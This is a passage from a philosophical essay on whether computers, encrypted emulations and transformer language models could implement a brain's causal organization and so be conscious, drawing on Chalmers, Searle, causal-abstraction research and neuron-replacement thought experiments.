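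Wegloop and Vach object that this reply leads to far too many experiences. They calculate that in a shaken box of sand, some selection of grains will almost always pass from any chosen input to any chosen output. But the observer selects those grains afterwards, to match only one input and one output. Chalmers's definition requires that the same grains would have responded correctly to a different input, and nothing ensures this. More seriously, the philosopher Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once, and that this undermines the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind. But both guests meet the conditions for implementation, and whether two minds in one machine would be absurd or only surprising is a question about minds.

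A commenter on a LessWrong post about encrypted minds worries that any string of bits encodes every possible mind, given the right decoding. This is true of a single string if the key can be as long as the string. But if one short key must also work at every later step, and in states the computer never enters, there is very little freedom in how to decode the bits. If we allowed a new key for each step, the keys would supply all the structure, as the mapping did for the clock and the dial.

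### Does it matter where the key is?

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor (2025) assumes that digital computers can be conscious and argues that encrypted ones can be too. When the key is nearby, encryption is just another virtualization layer. A company could encrypt the emulated people who work for it and later decrypt their work, which might include papers about consciousness. It would be odd if no one had been conscious while producing that work. If the key is then moved away a centimetre at a time, there shouldn't be a particular distance at which the consciousness disappears. Destroying the key once it is a light year away shouldn't make a difference where the computer is.

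For implementation, the same result follows more directly, because Chalmers's conditions on the guest's internal states don't involve the key. Losing the key does affect the guest's outputs. With it, an engineer could connect the host to a robot body for the guest to control. Chalmers thinks there should generally be further restrictions on which physical inputs and outputs count, though he doesn't list them. If those restrictions exclude outputs that nobody can ever decode, the host still implements the guest's internal workings but not its outputs.

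A guest can use encrypted information without the key to decrypt it. Aaronson, in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, retells an example from the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt. She uploads her brain to a computer and encrypts the upload with that key. The encrypted Alice can now read the emails, although getting their contents back out would take an impossibly long time. This is unsurprising in terms of implementation, because Alice and the emails are encrypted in the same way, so the computer can combine them according to the guest's rules.

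Taylor concludes from cases like this that either minds go beyond reality or reality goes beyond physics, because the encrypted mind knows what it is experiencing but nobody could efficiently work this out from a complete physical description of the computer. One commenter replies that a rainbow's appearance may also be impossible to compute efficiently from the state of every particle, and nobody concludes that rainbows go beyond physics. Taylor accepts the parallel and thinks a rainbow that hard to compute would raise the same puzzle. The commenter is distinguishing what the physical state determines from what can be computed from it efficiently. That distinction is enough for implementation, since the physical state can determine which guest state the host is in even if finding out would take longer than the age of the universe.

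The best argument against the encrypted guest rests on Kanai and Ma's fourth condition, which requires a group of states to make a difference to how the system behaves. In an ordinary host, a stored 1 and a stored 0 are different voltages, and transistors respond to the difference. In the encrypted host, no circuit responds to whether a number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3. The remainders affect only later remainders. If a decoder were driving a robot's arm, they would also affect the arm, but only while the decoder had the key. Kanai and Ma don't say whether affecting other groups of the same kind is enough to meet the condition. If it isn't, Taylor is wrong that the key's location doesn't matter.

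Aaronson tentatively suggests a different reason why the encrypted simulation might not be conscious. Perhaps a conscious system has to keep irreversibly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into lasting, large-scale records. The fluctuations wouldn't be encrypted, so they would leak information, and the encrypted simulation might no longer work. Aaronson isn't convinced of this speculation, but says it would resolve many puzzles. It would be an extra requirement for having a mind, and an ordinary unencrypted emulation would probably fail it too, because engineers design digital computers so that such fluctuations don't affect the results.

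## Could a transformer be the host?

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols) and predicts the next one. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the usual design, in which each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that passes through a fixed series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from every token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the result. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Each run is called a pass. A cache stores the keys and values of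 past tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, normally come from training and stay fixed while it runs.

### Writing an emulator, being one, and sounding like a person

Suppose someone asks a language model to emulate a brain. The model might write a simulation program and send it to an ordinary computer to run. The ordinary computer is then the host. The model only wrote the program, and the emulation would continue if someone switched the model off.

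The model might instead run the brain automaton by writing out one state after another in its context, the sequence of tokens it can attend to. The host is then the model together with the stored sequence and the software that feeds tokens back in. This works only if the model computes each transition correctly. An engineer who didn't trust training to achieve this could calculate some or all of the weights instead, so that the network executes programs.

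A model can produce human-like text without having the components of a brain automaton. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that two methods, such as bubble sort and merge sort, can give the same outputs for the same inputs and still be different methods. Predicting text may lead a model to do some things the way people do them. But a model trained on someone's writing resembles the model built from a diary, which has to make up whatever the diary leaves out. Chalmers's principle therefore gives no reason to think that a chatbot has a human being's experiences, or that it has no experiences at all.

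### What transformers can execute

Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that an idealized transformer can simulate any Turing machine if it writes intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before its answer. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou and colleagues described how to choose weights so that a transformer placed in a loop runs simple machine code, with both the instructions and the memory in its input.

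In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 without changing its weights. They translated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Each rule reads the first two symbols of a string and adds one or two symbols to the end, after which the first symbol is deleted. They then found a single prompt with which the model applied every rule correctly.

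Because the model reads only the prompt and two symbols at a time, those 2,027 checks cover every transition, including any that a particular run never uses. Nobody could check an ordinary conversation this way, because the model also attends to everything written earlier, and a transition that is correct after one history might be wrong after another.

The result depends on two assumptions. The string must be able to grow without limit, while something outside the model stores it and moves the model's window along. The model must also be deterministic, always choosing its most probable token. Chatbots often choose at random among the likely tokens. If a model choosing this way picked the right token 99.99 per cent of the time, it would have a 37 per cent chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake.

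Being universal doesn't make the model an emulated brain. A laptop is universal too, up to the limits of its memory, and it implements a brain automaton only while it is running one.

Turing machines are also slow, because they must move along a tape to reach each piece of data. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that transformers can simulate an idealized ordinary computer with little extra work per instruction. The chain of thought records each change to memory as an address and a new value. In one version of the proof, the model's numbers have fixed precision, but its vectors must be longer for longer runs. The other versions keep the vectors at a fixed length, but they need more precise numbers for longer runs and a change to the usual design, such as feeding back vectors instead of tokens. All the versions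 use "hard" attention, which reads only the best-matching tokens. Ordinary attention blends in a little of every earlier token, so the proofs don't apply directly to commercial models.

Engineers have also built working examples. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, describes a seven-layer transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language into which programmers can translate programs written in C. The model runs a program by writing a trace, a sequence of tokens that records what each instruction does. To read memory address i, it uses the query (i, 1), and the key for each address j is (2j, −j²). Their match score is

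2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j = i. The model runs programs for millions of steps, at more than 30,000 tokens a second.

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) added arithmetic circuits to two existing language models without any training. One of the models got 99.17 per cent of six-digit sums and products right when the circuits used 16-bit numbers, and all of them right when the circuits used 32-bit numbers. So whether a machine implements an automaton or only nearly does can depend on its numerical precision. Sah also notes that a single pass has a fixed depth, so a program that may loop any number of times needs a trace.

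The work that most resembles brain emulation is *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026), in which the guest is itself a neural network. A compiler turns the trained guest's calculations into extra layers of the host model. Training kept those calculations within the limits of the host's number format so that the host could reproduce them exactly.

A brain would be much harder to run as a trace. One second of the fly model would need about 2.5 billion tokens, even if we used only one token for each of a neuron's two main numbers at every step and ignored spikes in transit. Writing that many tokens at 30,000 a second would take nearly a day.

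### The two-component automaton as a string of tokens

None of these papers addresses whether a trace meets Chalmers's conditions for implementation, so the analysis here is original to this report. It uses the automaton with the rules x′ = y and y′ = x XOR u.

Suppose a transformer has a vocabulary of six tokens: x=0, x=1, y=0, y=1, u=0 and u=1. Each step of the guest takes three places in the sequence, one each for x, y and u. The model writes the x and y tokens, and the surroundings supply the u tokens. To write a new x, the model copies the value of the latest y. To write a new y, it computes the XOR of the latest u and the x from the previous step. The transformer needs no scratch cell, because the old x token stays in the sequence after the model writes the new one.

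The table shows what happens when the guest starts at (0, 0) with u held at 1, and what happens if someone interferes.

| Interference | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Change step 1's y to 0 before the model uses it | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Change step 0's y to 1 after step 1 is complete | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
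| Change every new y to 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Changing the latest y has exactly the effect that the guest's rules require. Changing the y from step 0 falsifies the record and does nothing else, because the model never looks at that token again. (If the model has already processed a token, the change has to reach the cache. Later passes read the stored keys and values, not the text on the screen.)

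A token far back in the sequence can still be current. In a design like that of Li and colleagues, which records only changes to memory, the present value of y might be in a token the model wrote a thousand steps ago. Changing that token would change the guest's present state.

Holding y at 0 takes more work because every new y token comes out as 1 (last row of the table), and someone has to change each one. In this respect the transformer resembles the unrolled network, not the register machine.

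### A loop that runs through the output

The transformer only partly resembles an unrolled network, because the same weights write every y token, whereas each y node in an unrolled network has its own wiring. One lasting change to the transformer, such as preventing it from ever writing y=1, would therefore hold y at 0 for the rest of the run. Clamping a component normally includes this kind of change. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe an intervention on a Turing machine as holding a cell of the tape at some value and blocking any attempt to rewrite it. The transformer has no such cell for y, but a single mechanism produces all of y's values.

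The transformer also has a loop. Signals travel only forwards during a pass, but each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass through the same weights. Someone who thinks minds need loops might accept this one, or might object that it passes through outside software and carries only one token at a time.

The trace fails Chalmers's strict requirement of separate physical regions, because y is in a new place at every step. But a computer with virtual memory, which relies on pointers, fails it too. Attention acts as a pointer in the transformer, so the model itself finds the latest y, whereas someone studying an unrolled network has to keep track of which node counts as y. If we accept pointers, then, there is a stronger case that the transformer implements the guest than that the unrolled network does.

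The answer may also depend on how engineers store the cache. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) describes a kind of hard attention in which each query reads only the latest token with exactly the same key. Older tokens with that key are never read again, so Brösamle stores the cache as a dictionary in which a new value overwrites the old one. If all y tokens have the same key, y has one entry that lasts for the whole run, and we can clamp y by holding that entry fixed. The same model could also run with an ordinary cache, which keeps every y token. It would write the same tokens either way, but y would have its own cell only in the machine that uses the dictionary. It's hard to believe that a mind could depend on this choice, so the strict requirement looks more like a convenient test than part of what implementation is.

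The question doesn't arise for every transformer. *Loom* (Turkcan 2026) describes one that runs programs compiled from C without writing a trace. Its whole state is a grid of numbers with 155 rows and 1,024 columns. Each pass carries out one instruction and replaces the grid with the result. A variable such as y can stay in one column throughout, much as it would in one memory cell of an ordinary computer.

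### Testing a network that nobody programmed

The designers of these machines know which tokens or columns stand for which variables. Nobody knows this in advance for a network that learned from data, so researchers have to propose a mapping and test it. Geiger and colleagues treat implementation as *causal abstraction*, a relation between a detailed causal model L, such as a neural network, and a simpler one H, such as an algorithm. A function τ translates states of L into states of H, and a function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers, the two must satisfy

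τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H with ω(i))

where Run gives the values that all the variables take. As in Kanai and Ma's definition of realization, it mustn't matter whether we intervene first or translate first. Chalmers's CSAs fit this scheme, with their components as the variables.

The usual test is an *interchange intervention*. Suppose a network receives two shapes and two faces, and has to output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes whether the shapes match (B₁) and whether the faces match (B₂), then compares the two answers. To test whether the network does this, researchers run it on an input with matching shapes and different faces, for which the right answer is "no". They also run it on an input with matching faces, and copy the activity that supposedly stands for B₂ from this second run into the first. If the mapping is right, the network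 should now output "yes". *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes how researchers use a network's accuracy after such swaps as a graded measure of how well an algorithm describes the network.

The same test would work on the token trace. We could take whatever the attention operation retrieves when the latest y is 1, and copy it into a run in which the latest y is 0. The model should then write x=1.

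In trained networks, the variables rarely correspond to individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not match B₁ and B₂ to separate sets of neurons in a network trained on the shapes and faces task. The researchers matched them after rotating the space of the neurons' activity, so that each variable corresponded to a weighted combination of neurons.

Geiger and colleagues assume for simplicity that the causal models contain no loops, and they suggest unrolling a looped system through time. This would turn y into a series of variables, one for each step. An unrolled network already has that form, so a test on those variables couldn't distinguish the network from a register machine. Interchange interventions can show that a network makes the right transitions, but not whether it has a lasting component like y.

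### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

A rotation is a simple mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. They proved that any network that solves a task then counts as implementing any algorithm for that task, under some fairly mild further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite strings of text can.
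- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Some pattern of activity in each layer would produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the mapping can recover the input from a layer's activity, calculate the values the algorithm's variables should have, and find a pattern of activity that leads to the required answer. The mapping then does the algorithm's work, as the labels did for the weighing scale that "tested" for primes.

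Their experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task. The experiments used the Pythia family of language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible enough mapping, even models with random weights, which couldn't complete the sentences on their own, gave the algorithm's answer after 100 per cent of the swaps. Linear mappings, which include rotations, came close to this only when the model was fully trained.

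The flexible mappings did much worse on names that weren't in their training data. This drop is a useful warning sign in practice, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists even if nobody can find it.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the result and say that such networks implement the algorithms in a minimal sense. They add that these implementations explain little, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs. This answer may be enough for someone who wants to explain a network's behaviour, but not for Chalmers, whose principle ties experience to organization. If any network that behaved like a person implemented every automaton with that behaviour, it would have the experiences that go with all of them, and having the organization of a person's brain would mean only behaving like that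 person.

Chalmers therefore needs limits on mappings here, as he did for rocks and dials. Allowing only linear mappings would block the theorem but may exclude too much. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences of symbols in a way that no linear mapping can recover, and nothing in Chalmers's account suggests that these networks lack the relevant organization.

This casts little doubt on the transformers that engineers built to run programs, because the designers chose simple mappings and fixed them before the run. For example, the token y=1 means that y is 1. The result matters more for claims about ordinary chatbots. If someone trained a flexible mapping to find part of a brain automaton in a chatbot's activity, success would be very weak evidence that the part was there, since the same method finds algorithms in networks with random weights.

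## Does it matter that a processor carries every interaction?

On the one-processor host, changing the y cell at a step boundary changes the next x, as the guest's rule x′ = y requires. But the two cells interact only through the processor, which fetches the instruction x := y from memory, reads the y cell, holds the value in a register and writes it into the x cell. The same circuits then carry the influence of x and u on y. In a brain, one neuron releases a chemical at a synapse and the next neuron responds, without anything fetching an instruction.

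Some people think this difference means the computer lacks the brain's causal organization. *From cacophony to hierarchy* draws that conclusion for views on which consciousness depends on the physical system's own causal structure. Even if an algorithm has many parts that all depend on one another, a conventional computer runs it as a one-way sequence of operations through shared hardware. On these views, a conscious machine would need a highly parallel design with something like the brain's loops built into it. Wiese (2024), in *Artificial Consciousness*, describes a similar difference in what the paper calls causal flow. A conventional computer loads data from memory, processes them and stores them again, whereas a brain doesn't keep memory and processing apart. Wiese suggests that causal flow could distinguish systems that replicate consciousness from those that only simulate it.

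One doesn't have to be a biological naturalist to take this line. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role among other states. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* that this doesn't straightforwardly imply that a digital computer could be conscious by running the right program. A functionalist could hold that the roles have to belong to physical parts that act on one another, and that parts don't do this in the required way when a processor carries every interaction between them.

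### Intermediaries and scripts

The processor's role as an intermediary can't be the whole problem, because neurons also interact through intermediaries. When a spike reaches the end of a nerve fibre, calcium flows in, the cell releases molecules into a narrow gap, and the molecules open channels in the next cell. Chalmers's notion of causal topology deliberately leaves out these intermediate steps. It allows any link to be replaced with another, provided that the same things still depend on one another.

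A sharper objection is that a computer follows a script. In a brain, event A causes event B. On this view, a program sets one flag to represent A and then another to represent B, and the program alone causes both. This is true of a recording, which would set the second flag whatever happened to the first. In an emulator, the instruction makes the processor check the first flag before setting the second, so if someone clears the first, the second stays clear too.

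By the usual interventionist test, A is a cause of B if changing A from outside, while leaving alone everything that doesn't lie between them, would change B. By this test, y is a cause of the next value of x. Whether it is a *direct* cause depends on what else we include in the description. If we include only x, y and u, y is a direct cause. If we add the register, y acts on x only through the register, because holding the register's value fixed would stop y from having any effect. But the same is true of two neurons once we add the molecules that pass between them.

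Sloman and Chrisley (2003), in *Virtual Machines and Consciousness*, argue that events in virtual machines are real causes. On their view, virtual-machine functionalism, a mind consists of many coexisting states that interact, as the parts of a running program do. We rely on causes of this kind all the time. Deleting a word in a text editor makes the following lines move up, and if they don't, the programmer looks for a mistake in the program before suspecting the transistors. If the claim that voltages cause everything in a computer were a good reason to deny that one stored value affects another, the claim that molecules cause everything in a brain would be a good reason to deny that one neuron affects another.

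Universality guarantees that an ordinary computer can calculate what another machine would do, but not that it has the other machine's causal structure. A sufficiently large output table could also give the right answers. People with a background in computing sometimes dismiss the objection by arguing that if some unusual machine could have the brain's causal structure, an ordinary computer could simulate that machine and so have the structure too. This argument assumes that simulating a machine reproduces its causal structure, which is the point in dispute.

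### Drawing the arrows

The objection sounds more convincing when it is put in terms of diagrams. Suppose we draw every event in a system as a point, with time running up the page, and draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the diagram of a neuron adding up its inputs, many arrows converge on one place. The diagram of a Turing machine doing the same sum looks nothing like this, because it shows one head moving back and forth along a tape.

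We can draw both diagrams completely for the two-component automaton. Leaving out the output, a guest step has three arrows: from y to the new x, from x to the new y, and from u to the new y. The host's diagram has many more. The influence of y passes through a register to reach x, the influence of x passes through the scratch cell t as well, and the stored instructions and the program counter have arrows into every operation. But if we treat the program as a fixed background and replace each chain of intermediaries with a single arrow, only the guest's three arrows remain.

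A complete diagram of a brain would show molecules and not neurons. We get a picture of neurons acting on neurons only by shrinking that diagram. Complete diagrams would also differ enormously between two people's brains, and between one person's brain on Monday and on Tuesday. A critic who objects to shrinking because the question is about the machine as it really is therefore needs a rule that lets us shrink a synapse but not a processor.

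Perhaps a system has a given pattern of interaction only if the links in the pattern have separate machinery. This requirement is fairly natural, and it would distinguish the brain from the computer. Different synapses consist of different molecules, so each arrow in the brain's diagram stands for its own set of intermediate parts, whereas every arrow in the computer's diagram stands for interactions carried by the same processor.

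This is probably the strongest form of the objection, but its rule looks doubtful when applied to other cases. Many telephone conversations can take turns on one cable, and what each caller says still affects the person listening. Sharing does change what happens when something breaks, because a cut cable silences every conversation at once. Similarly, a fault in the processor's XOR circuit would corrupt every XOR in the emulation, whereas damage to a synapse affects only one connection. But the computer can also lose a single connection, if someone sets its stored strength to zero. So it can fail in all the separate ways the brain can, and also in some ways that affect the whole emulation.

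A CSA doesn't specify which links fail together, so by Chalmers's definition these extra faults make no difference. Anyone who added them to the definition would have to explain why an experience should depend on a breakdown that never happens. That is hard to believe for the same reason it was hard to believe that Maudlin's strip of metal could affect experience.

### Parts that do their own work

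The telephone comparison is incomplete because the people on the line talk and listen by themselves, whereas the x and y cells would never change if the processor stopped. In an online discussion of Mogensen's paper on fading qualia, one commenter denies that a digital mind is causally isomorphic to a brain, even when we ignore many of the brain's details. The commenter considers this a reason, though not a decisive one, to be less sure that digital minds are conscious.

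*Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller 2023) develops this worry more systematically. According to a forum summary of the same name, the various proposals share the idea that the parts that play the roles in an organization must have a certain cohesiveness, or integrity. Several plausible requirements of this kind would prevent a digital system built with current techniques from being conscious, even if it had the same functional organization as a human brain.

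Three such requirements apply directly to emulation. The things that play the roles should correspond straightforwardly to the machine's material parts, play those roles through their own internal causal powers, and continue to exist over time. On the simple host, the x cell meets the first and last requirements, since one cell stands for x throughout the run. A transformer that writes a new y token at every step less easily meets the last.

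The processor makes it hard to meet the requirement about internal powers. A memory cell can hold a value and, when the processor selects it, set the voltage on a wire. Unlike a neuron, it can't compute its own next value. We could count the cell and the processor together as the thing that plays x's role, but then the same processor would be part of everything that plays a role. Neuromorphic chips whose neurons share circuits have this problem on a smaller scale.

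A machine that breaks this requirement still seems to implement the automaton. When someone does long division on paper, the digits don't rewrite themselves, but the person with pencil and paper still divides. The requirement is more plausible as a condition for being conscious. A critic can then grant that the host implements the brain automaton, but argue that the parts of a conscious system have to do their own work.

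### Oscillations in a grid of numbers

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, gives a neuroscientific reason to care about physical relations between parts. Drawing on the work of the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, he bets that experience depends on two brain processes that influence each other: the firing of individual neurons, and large-scale electrical oscillations in which ions move rhythmically across cell membranes without making neurons fire. The oscillations make neurons more or less ready to fire, and the firing alters the oscillations. Two neurons that fire at slightly different times may be acting as parts of different groups.

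Godfrey-Smith doesn't think a computer could reproduce the brain's oscillations by using memory addresses as a coordinate system and writing values to them very quickly, because that would only represent the oscillations. He thinks the machine would need some version of the process itself, "with the right kind of relations between parts", and that relations that merely map onto the neural ones aren't enough.

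Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that the parts of a computer do affect one another, in genuine patterns of oscillation. He concludes that the computer replicates the structure of the brain's dynamics at a certain level of abstraction. He thinks the real disagreement is about which level of abstraction matters for consciousness.

Chalmers is right that the stored numbers are more than a display, because changing one changes others later. But when the numbers oscillate, the voltages in memory do not follow the same pattern. Suppose a number standing for the voltage at some point in the brain rises steadily from 7 to 8 to 9. In binary, these are 0111, 1000 and 1001. The first change flips all four bits and the second flips only one, so no voltage in memory rises steadily with the number. The steady rise appears only when we group the bits and read them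 as a number, as the processor's arithmetic circuits in effect do. The processor also changes the numbers for different places in the brain one after another, whereas an oscillation in living tissue affects many cells together.

None of this prevents the host from implementing an automaton whose components are those numbers, but it shows how far the host's physical activity is from the activity that Godfrey-Smith thinks is the basis of experience. In a rejoinder, *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) puts the probability that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible at 10 per cent, and says that his aim was to show that the usual reasons for believing in them are not good ones. The main reasons are the thought experiments about replacing neurons.

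### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers's 1995 paper contains two such thought experiments. The one about dancing qualia, discussed earlier in connection with simulated storms, involves a switch that changes someone's experience from red to blue without their noticing. In the other, about fading qualia, chips replace a person's neurons one at a time, each doing the same local job as the neuron it replaces. Suppose the silicon system at the end feels nothing. Then the person's experience either vanishes completely when a single neuron is replaced, which would be strangely abrupt, or fades gradually.

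Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the gradual version, watching a basketball game with players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Joe's organization hasn't changed, so he says that the colours are dazzling. But by hypothesis he sees only a faint pink where he used to see a vivid red. Joe is healthy and reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about nearly everything in his own experience. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience wouldn't fade.

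Godfrey-Smith objects that the replacement could never be exact. A chip would respond a millisecond early or late, a hand would move a millimetre further, and these differences would build up as more neurons were replaced. If the person's internal processes and behaviour both change, he sees no reason to assume that experience stays the same. Chalmers again appeals to noise, since a brain's own timing is never exact. His argument requires only that the person continues to behave as a human being might, without large anomalies such as announcing that the colours are fading.

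Chalmers adds that surgeons may replace neurons in this way in the coming decades, which would give us evidence. If patients complained that their experiences were fading while the chips were otherwise working properly, that would be strong evidence against Chalmers's view. If they reported nothing unusual, we would know that the chips could do the neurons' work, but not that the patients' experiences had survived, since Joe wouldn't complain either.

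Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to a machine in which every neuron has its own chip and all the chips work at once. Such a machine has no central processor, so the argument does not yet support the same conclusion about an ordinary computer.

### From many demons to one

The remaining step comes from Chalmers's answer to the Chinese room, a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows a rule book for handling Chinese characters, and sends out replies that a native speaker might have written. Searle argues that the person is running a program for understanding Chinese without understanding any. He considered the objection that the program might simulate the neurons of a Chinese speaker, firing by firing. In response, he imagined the person operating a system of water pipes laid out like the speaker's brain, opening and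 closing valves according to instructions. Searle argues that neither the person nor the pipes understand Chinese.

Chalmers thinks that a room of this kind would have the brain's causal organization, however convoluted its workings. If there is a slip of paper for every neuron, the interactions among the slips mirror those among the neurons. To argue that the room would also have the brain's experiences, he imagines turning a brain into the room in small steps. First, a demon replaces each neuron and plays the same causal role. Then one demon takes over the work of two neighbours, and this continues until a single demon does all the work. The states of the neurons are now recorded on paper or in the demon's memory. Chalmers calls this demon "a kind of causal facilitator" and expects the experiences to belong to the whole system, not to the demon.

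Chalmers holds that experience is no more likely to change or disappear during these mergers than during the earlier replacement of neurons by chips. Computer hardware provides more realistic examples of the mergers than the demons do. A neuromorphic chip in which each circuit simulates many neurons in turn is a partial merger, and an ordinary processor running the fly model is a complete one.

### What merging changes

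Suppose two demons run the two-component automaton, one for x and one for y. Each has a slip of paper with a 0 or a 1 on it. Each demon reads the slips its rule mentions, works out its new value, and writes it down when a bell rings. If one demon does both jobs, it has to remember a value for one slip while it deals with the other, as the one-processor host does. The slips then show a state of the guest only at step boundaries, whereas with two demons they showed one all the time.

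Merging the demons into one also slows the emulation. In the fly model, each of the 127,400 neurons needs updating 10,000 times for every second of the fly's life. If each neuron had its own demon, and the demons all worked at once and took a second per update, emulating one second of the fly's life would take just under three hours. A single demon working at the same pace would need about 40 years.

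Merging the demons also changes their instructions. A demon in charge of one neuron only has to know that neuron's neighbours, but a demon in charge of all of them needs a list of every connection. One neuron now excites another because of an entry in that list, rather than because a particular demon is watching a particular slip. Someone could give the demon a different list and get a different brain, or an unrelated program such as payroll software.

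By Chalmers's definition, none of these changes affects the causal topology, because each slip still depends on the same slips as before. This is true more or less by construction, since the merged demon has to do the same work as the two it replaced. The mergers therefore can't persuade anyone who doubts that a single-processor computer implements the automaton, but they are relevant to whether a mind would survive the change.

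The argument about dancing qualia begins with two systems that have the same causal topology, and an opponent may object that merging the demons destroys the topology. But Chalmers can use a version that the opponent can accept without conceding anything about causal topology. Suppose that we install a single demon beside the two it would replace, with a switch to decide which of them does the work. The slips go through the same values either way, and would have responded in the same way to other inputs. (The single demon has to work faster than the others did, or the outside world will seem to speed up.) Everything the person says, remembers and concludes depends on the slips, so flipping the switch can't make the person think that something has changed.

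The argument assumes that a large change in someone's experience would make some difference to what they notice, and that noticing depends on how the slips affect one another. An opponent who rejects these assumptions for demons should probably reject them for silicon chips too. The argument doesn't also assume that a shared processor is harmless.

The order of the mergers matters a little. In the original argument, the two systems differ in less than a tenth of their parts. If demons merge in pairs, the change is much bigger at the last merger, which joins the two halves of the brain. Chalmers can avoid this by having one demon take over the neurons a few at a time. The opponent may then say that experience fades gradually as the work becomes less parallel, but the half-merged person would be in Joe's position, praising colours while barely experiencing them.

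### Taking the brain away

Joe's position may be less absurd than it seems. Mallah describes a case in which a person's experience must dwindle but the person can't notice. Someone removes a small part of a brain without replacing it, but supplies the neighbouring neurons with exactly the signals that the missing part would have sent. The rest of the brain carries on as before. The signals might be right through extraordinary luck, or, if the brain is artificial and its workings are predictable, someone could calculate them in advance.

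As more neurons are removed, eventually only a scrap of tissue is left, which still receives the right signals and does what it would have done anyway. The scrap is far too simple to have a person's experiences, so most of the experience must have gone. But the person could never have made a mental note of this, because the remaining neurons never did anything differently.

Mallah then fills the gaps with parts that send the right signals but contribute nothing to consciousness. The remaining neurons are in the same situation as before, so they should support the same partial consciousness. Someone who believes that silicon parts are mentally inert can therefore say, without contradiction, that experience shrinks during the replacement and nobody notices. As evidence that we judge our own experience poorly, Mallah points out that people rarely notice how much less detail they see at the edges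 of vision than at the centre.

Mallah criticizes Bishop's argument against the idea that minds depend on computation. Bishop imagines replacing neurons with parts that play back a fixed series of signals, which is correct for one run and would be wrong for any other. If an unnoticed change in experience were impossible, a brain made entirely of these parts would be fully conscious, and it would no longer matter whether a system could respond to other inputs.

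Chalmers's answer to Bishop's version is that his own argument requires the person's dispositions to stay the same, as well as their actual behaviour, and playback devices destroy many of those dispositions. The partial brain has also lost them, since the signals it receives no longer depend on what it does. So neither case is a counterexample to the principle of organizational invariance.

But Mallah's case does damage the argument for the principle. Chalmers can no longer rely on a general rule that people would notice a large change in their experience, because they wouldn't notice this one. He needs a narrower rule, on which people can't miss such a change as long as all the parts of their brain, or their replacements, still respond to one another properly. Some people will find that rule plausible, but it is much closer to the conclusion than the general rule was, and someone who thinks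 that a shared processor matters has little reason to grant it. However, Mallah shows only that experience *could* fade as the demons merge, and gives no reason to expect that it would.

### Chips that suppress deviations

Another argument concerns how processors work rather than their role as intermediaries. In *The Case for Neurons*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) prove a no-go theorem, which shows that certain assumptions together rule something out. Their main assumption is that consciousness is *dynamically relevant*, which roughly means that it affects how a system's states change over time. They combine this with the fact that manufacturers design and test processors to follow a specified computation and to prevent or suppress any departure from it. If consciousness always affects how a system's states change, but can't affect what happens on such a chip, then nothing that runs on the chip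 is conscious.

The theorem would apply equally to a digital chip with a separate circuit for every neuron, so it doesn't support the objection that a single processor carries every interaction. Kleiner and Ludwig assume that consciousness is dynamically relevant, and don't claim to have established it. A functionalist can agree that pain affects what a person does, and say that it does so by being part of the computation. On that view, a chip that follows its specification lets pain have its usual effects. The theorem rules out consciousness on the chip only if consciousness would make the chip depart from the specified computation.

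Someone who believes in such departures should expect them in brains too. Unless the brain automaton's rules included their effects, neurons would sometimes do things the rules didn't predict, and an emulation would gradually stop behaving like the original.

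## What does integrated information theory say about the emulating computer?

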